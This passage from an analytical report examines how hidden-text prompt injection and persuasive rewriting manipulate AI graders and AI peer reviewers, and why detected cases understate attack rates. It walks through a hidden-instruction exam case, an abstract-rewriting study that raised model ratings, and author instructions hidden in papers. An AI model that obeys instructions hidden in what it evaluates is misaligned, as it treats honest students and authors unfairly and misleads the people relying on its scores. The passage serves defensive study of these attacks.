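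설 (2026), in *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발*, reports that two students appealed and that one got the grade corrected after pointing out the effect of dark mode, a display setting with light text on a dark background. Dark mode can make hidden white text readable, so an honest student might follow the instruction as part of the question. The case shows that hidden text can pass from a classroom document into a chatbot, but it gives no evidence of how often students hide text in their own work to manipulate an AI grader.

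The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that students don't try. Courts publish rulings and anyone can search preprints, but student work and marks are private. To confirm that manipulation changed a grade, a school would need the submission as the grader received it, the original score, and several scores for the same work with the manipulation removed. Few teachers would have a reason to collect these for an answer that got a plausible mark.

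### Why counts of detections are not rates

The number of detected attempts depends on how visible the attacks are as well as on how many people attack. Ignoring false alarms,

detections = *N* × *a* × *h* × *d*

where *N* is the number of submissions, *a* is the share that contain an attack, *h* is the share of those attacks that leave a searchable trace, and *d* is the share of traces that someone finds. Suppose a school finds 10 attacks in 10,000 submissions. If half of all attacks leave a trace and the school finds every trace, there were 20 attacks. If only 2% leave a trace and the school finds half of them, there were 1,000. The same count fits an attack rate of 0.2% and one of 10%.

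The value of *h* varies greatly between families of attack. Software can find a white sentence in the seasons answer by comparing the text in the file with a picture of the page. A student who backs up the oval-orbit explanation with a confident, invented figure leaves no such trace, because a student who sincerely believed the figure would write the same answer. Visible pleas are easy to read, but it is hard to count how many are attempts at manipulation, since many students plead without meaning to manipulate anything.

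*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewriting only a paper's abstract raised ratings from Gemini 3 Flash by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with the strongest attack. The rewrite took about five minutes and cost a dollar. Because the result is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, no one could count how many authors have done this by searching published papers.

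*d* is also low for authors who avoid stock phrases, because Lin and Brown both searched for familiar wording and could easily have missed an original instruction. Authors can also remove the instruction before posting a preprint or publishing the final version. Lin therefore treats the 18 papers as a minimum.

The formula doesn't include whether an attempt succeeded. Failures are probably overrepresented among detected cases, because a blocked filing attracts attention and an undeserved good review looks like any other good review. A conference could learn more from records it already holds. ICML's planted phrases identify some of the reviews that a model wrote. If the organisers also searched the reviewed papers for instructions from the authors, they could compare the models' scores for papers with and without them, though they might find too few papers with instructions to draw a conclusion.
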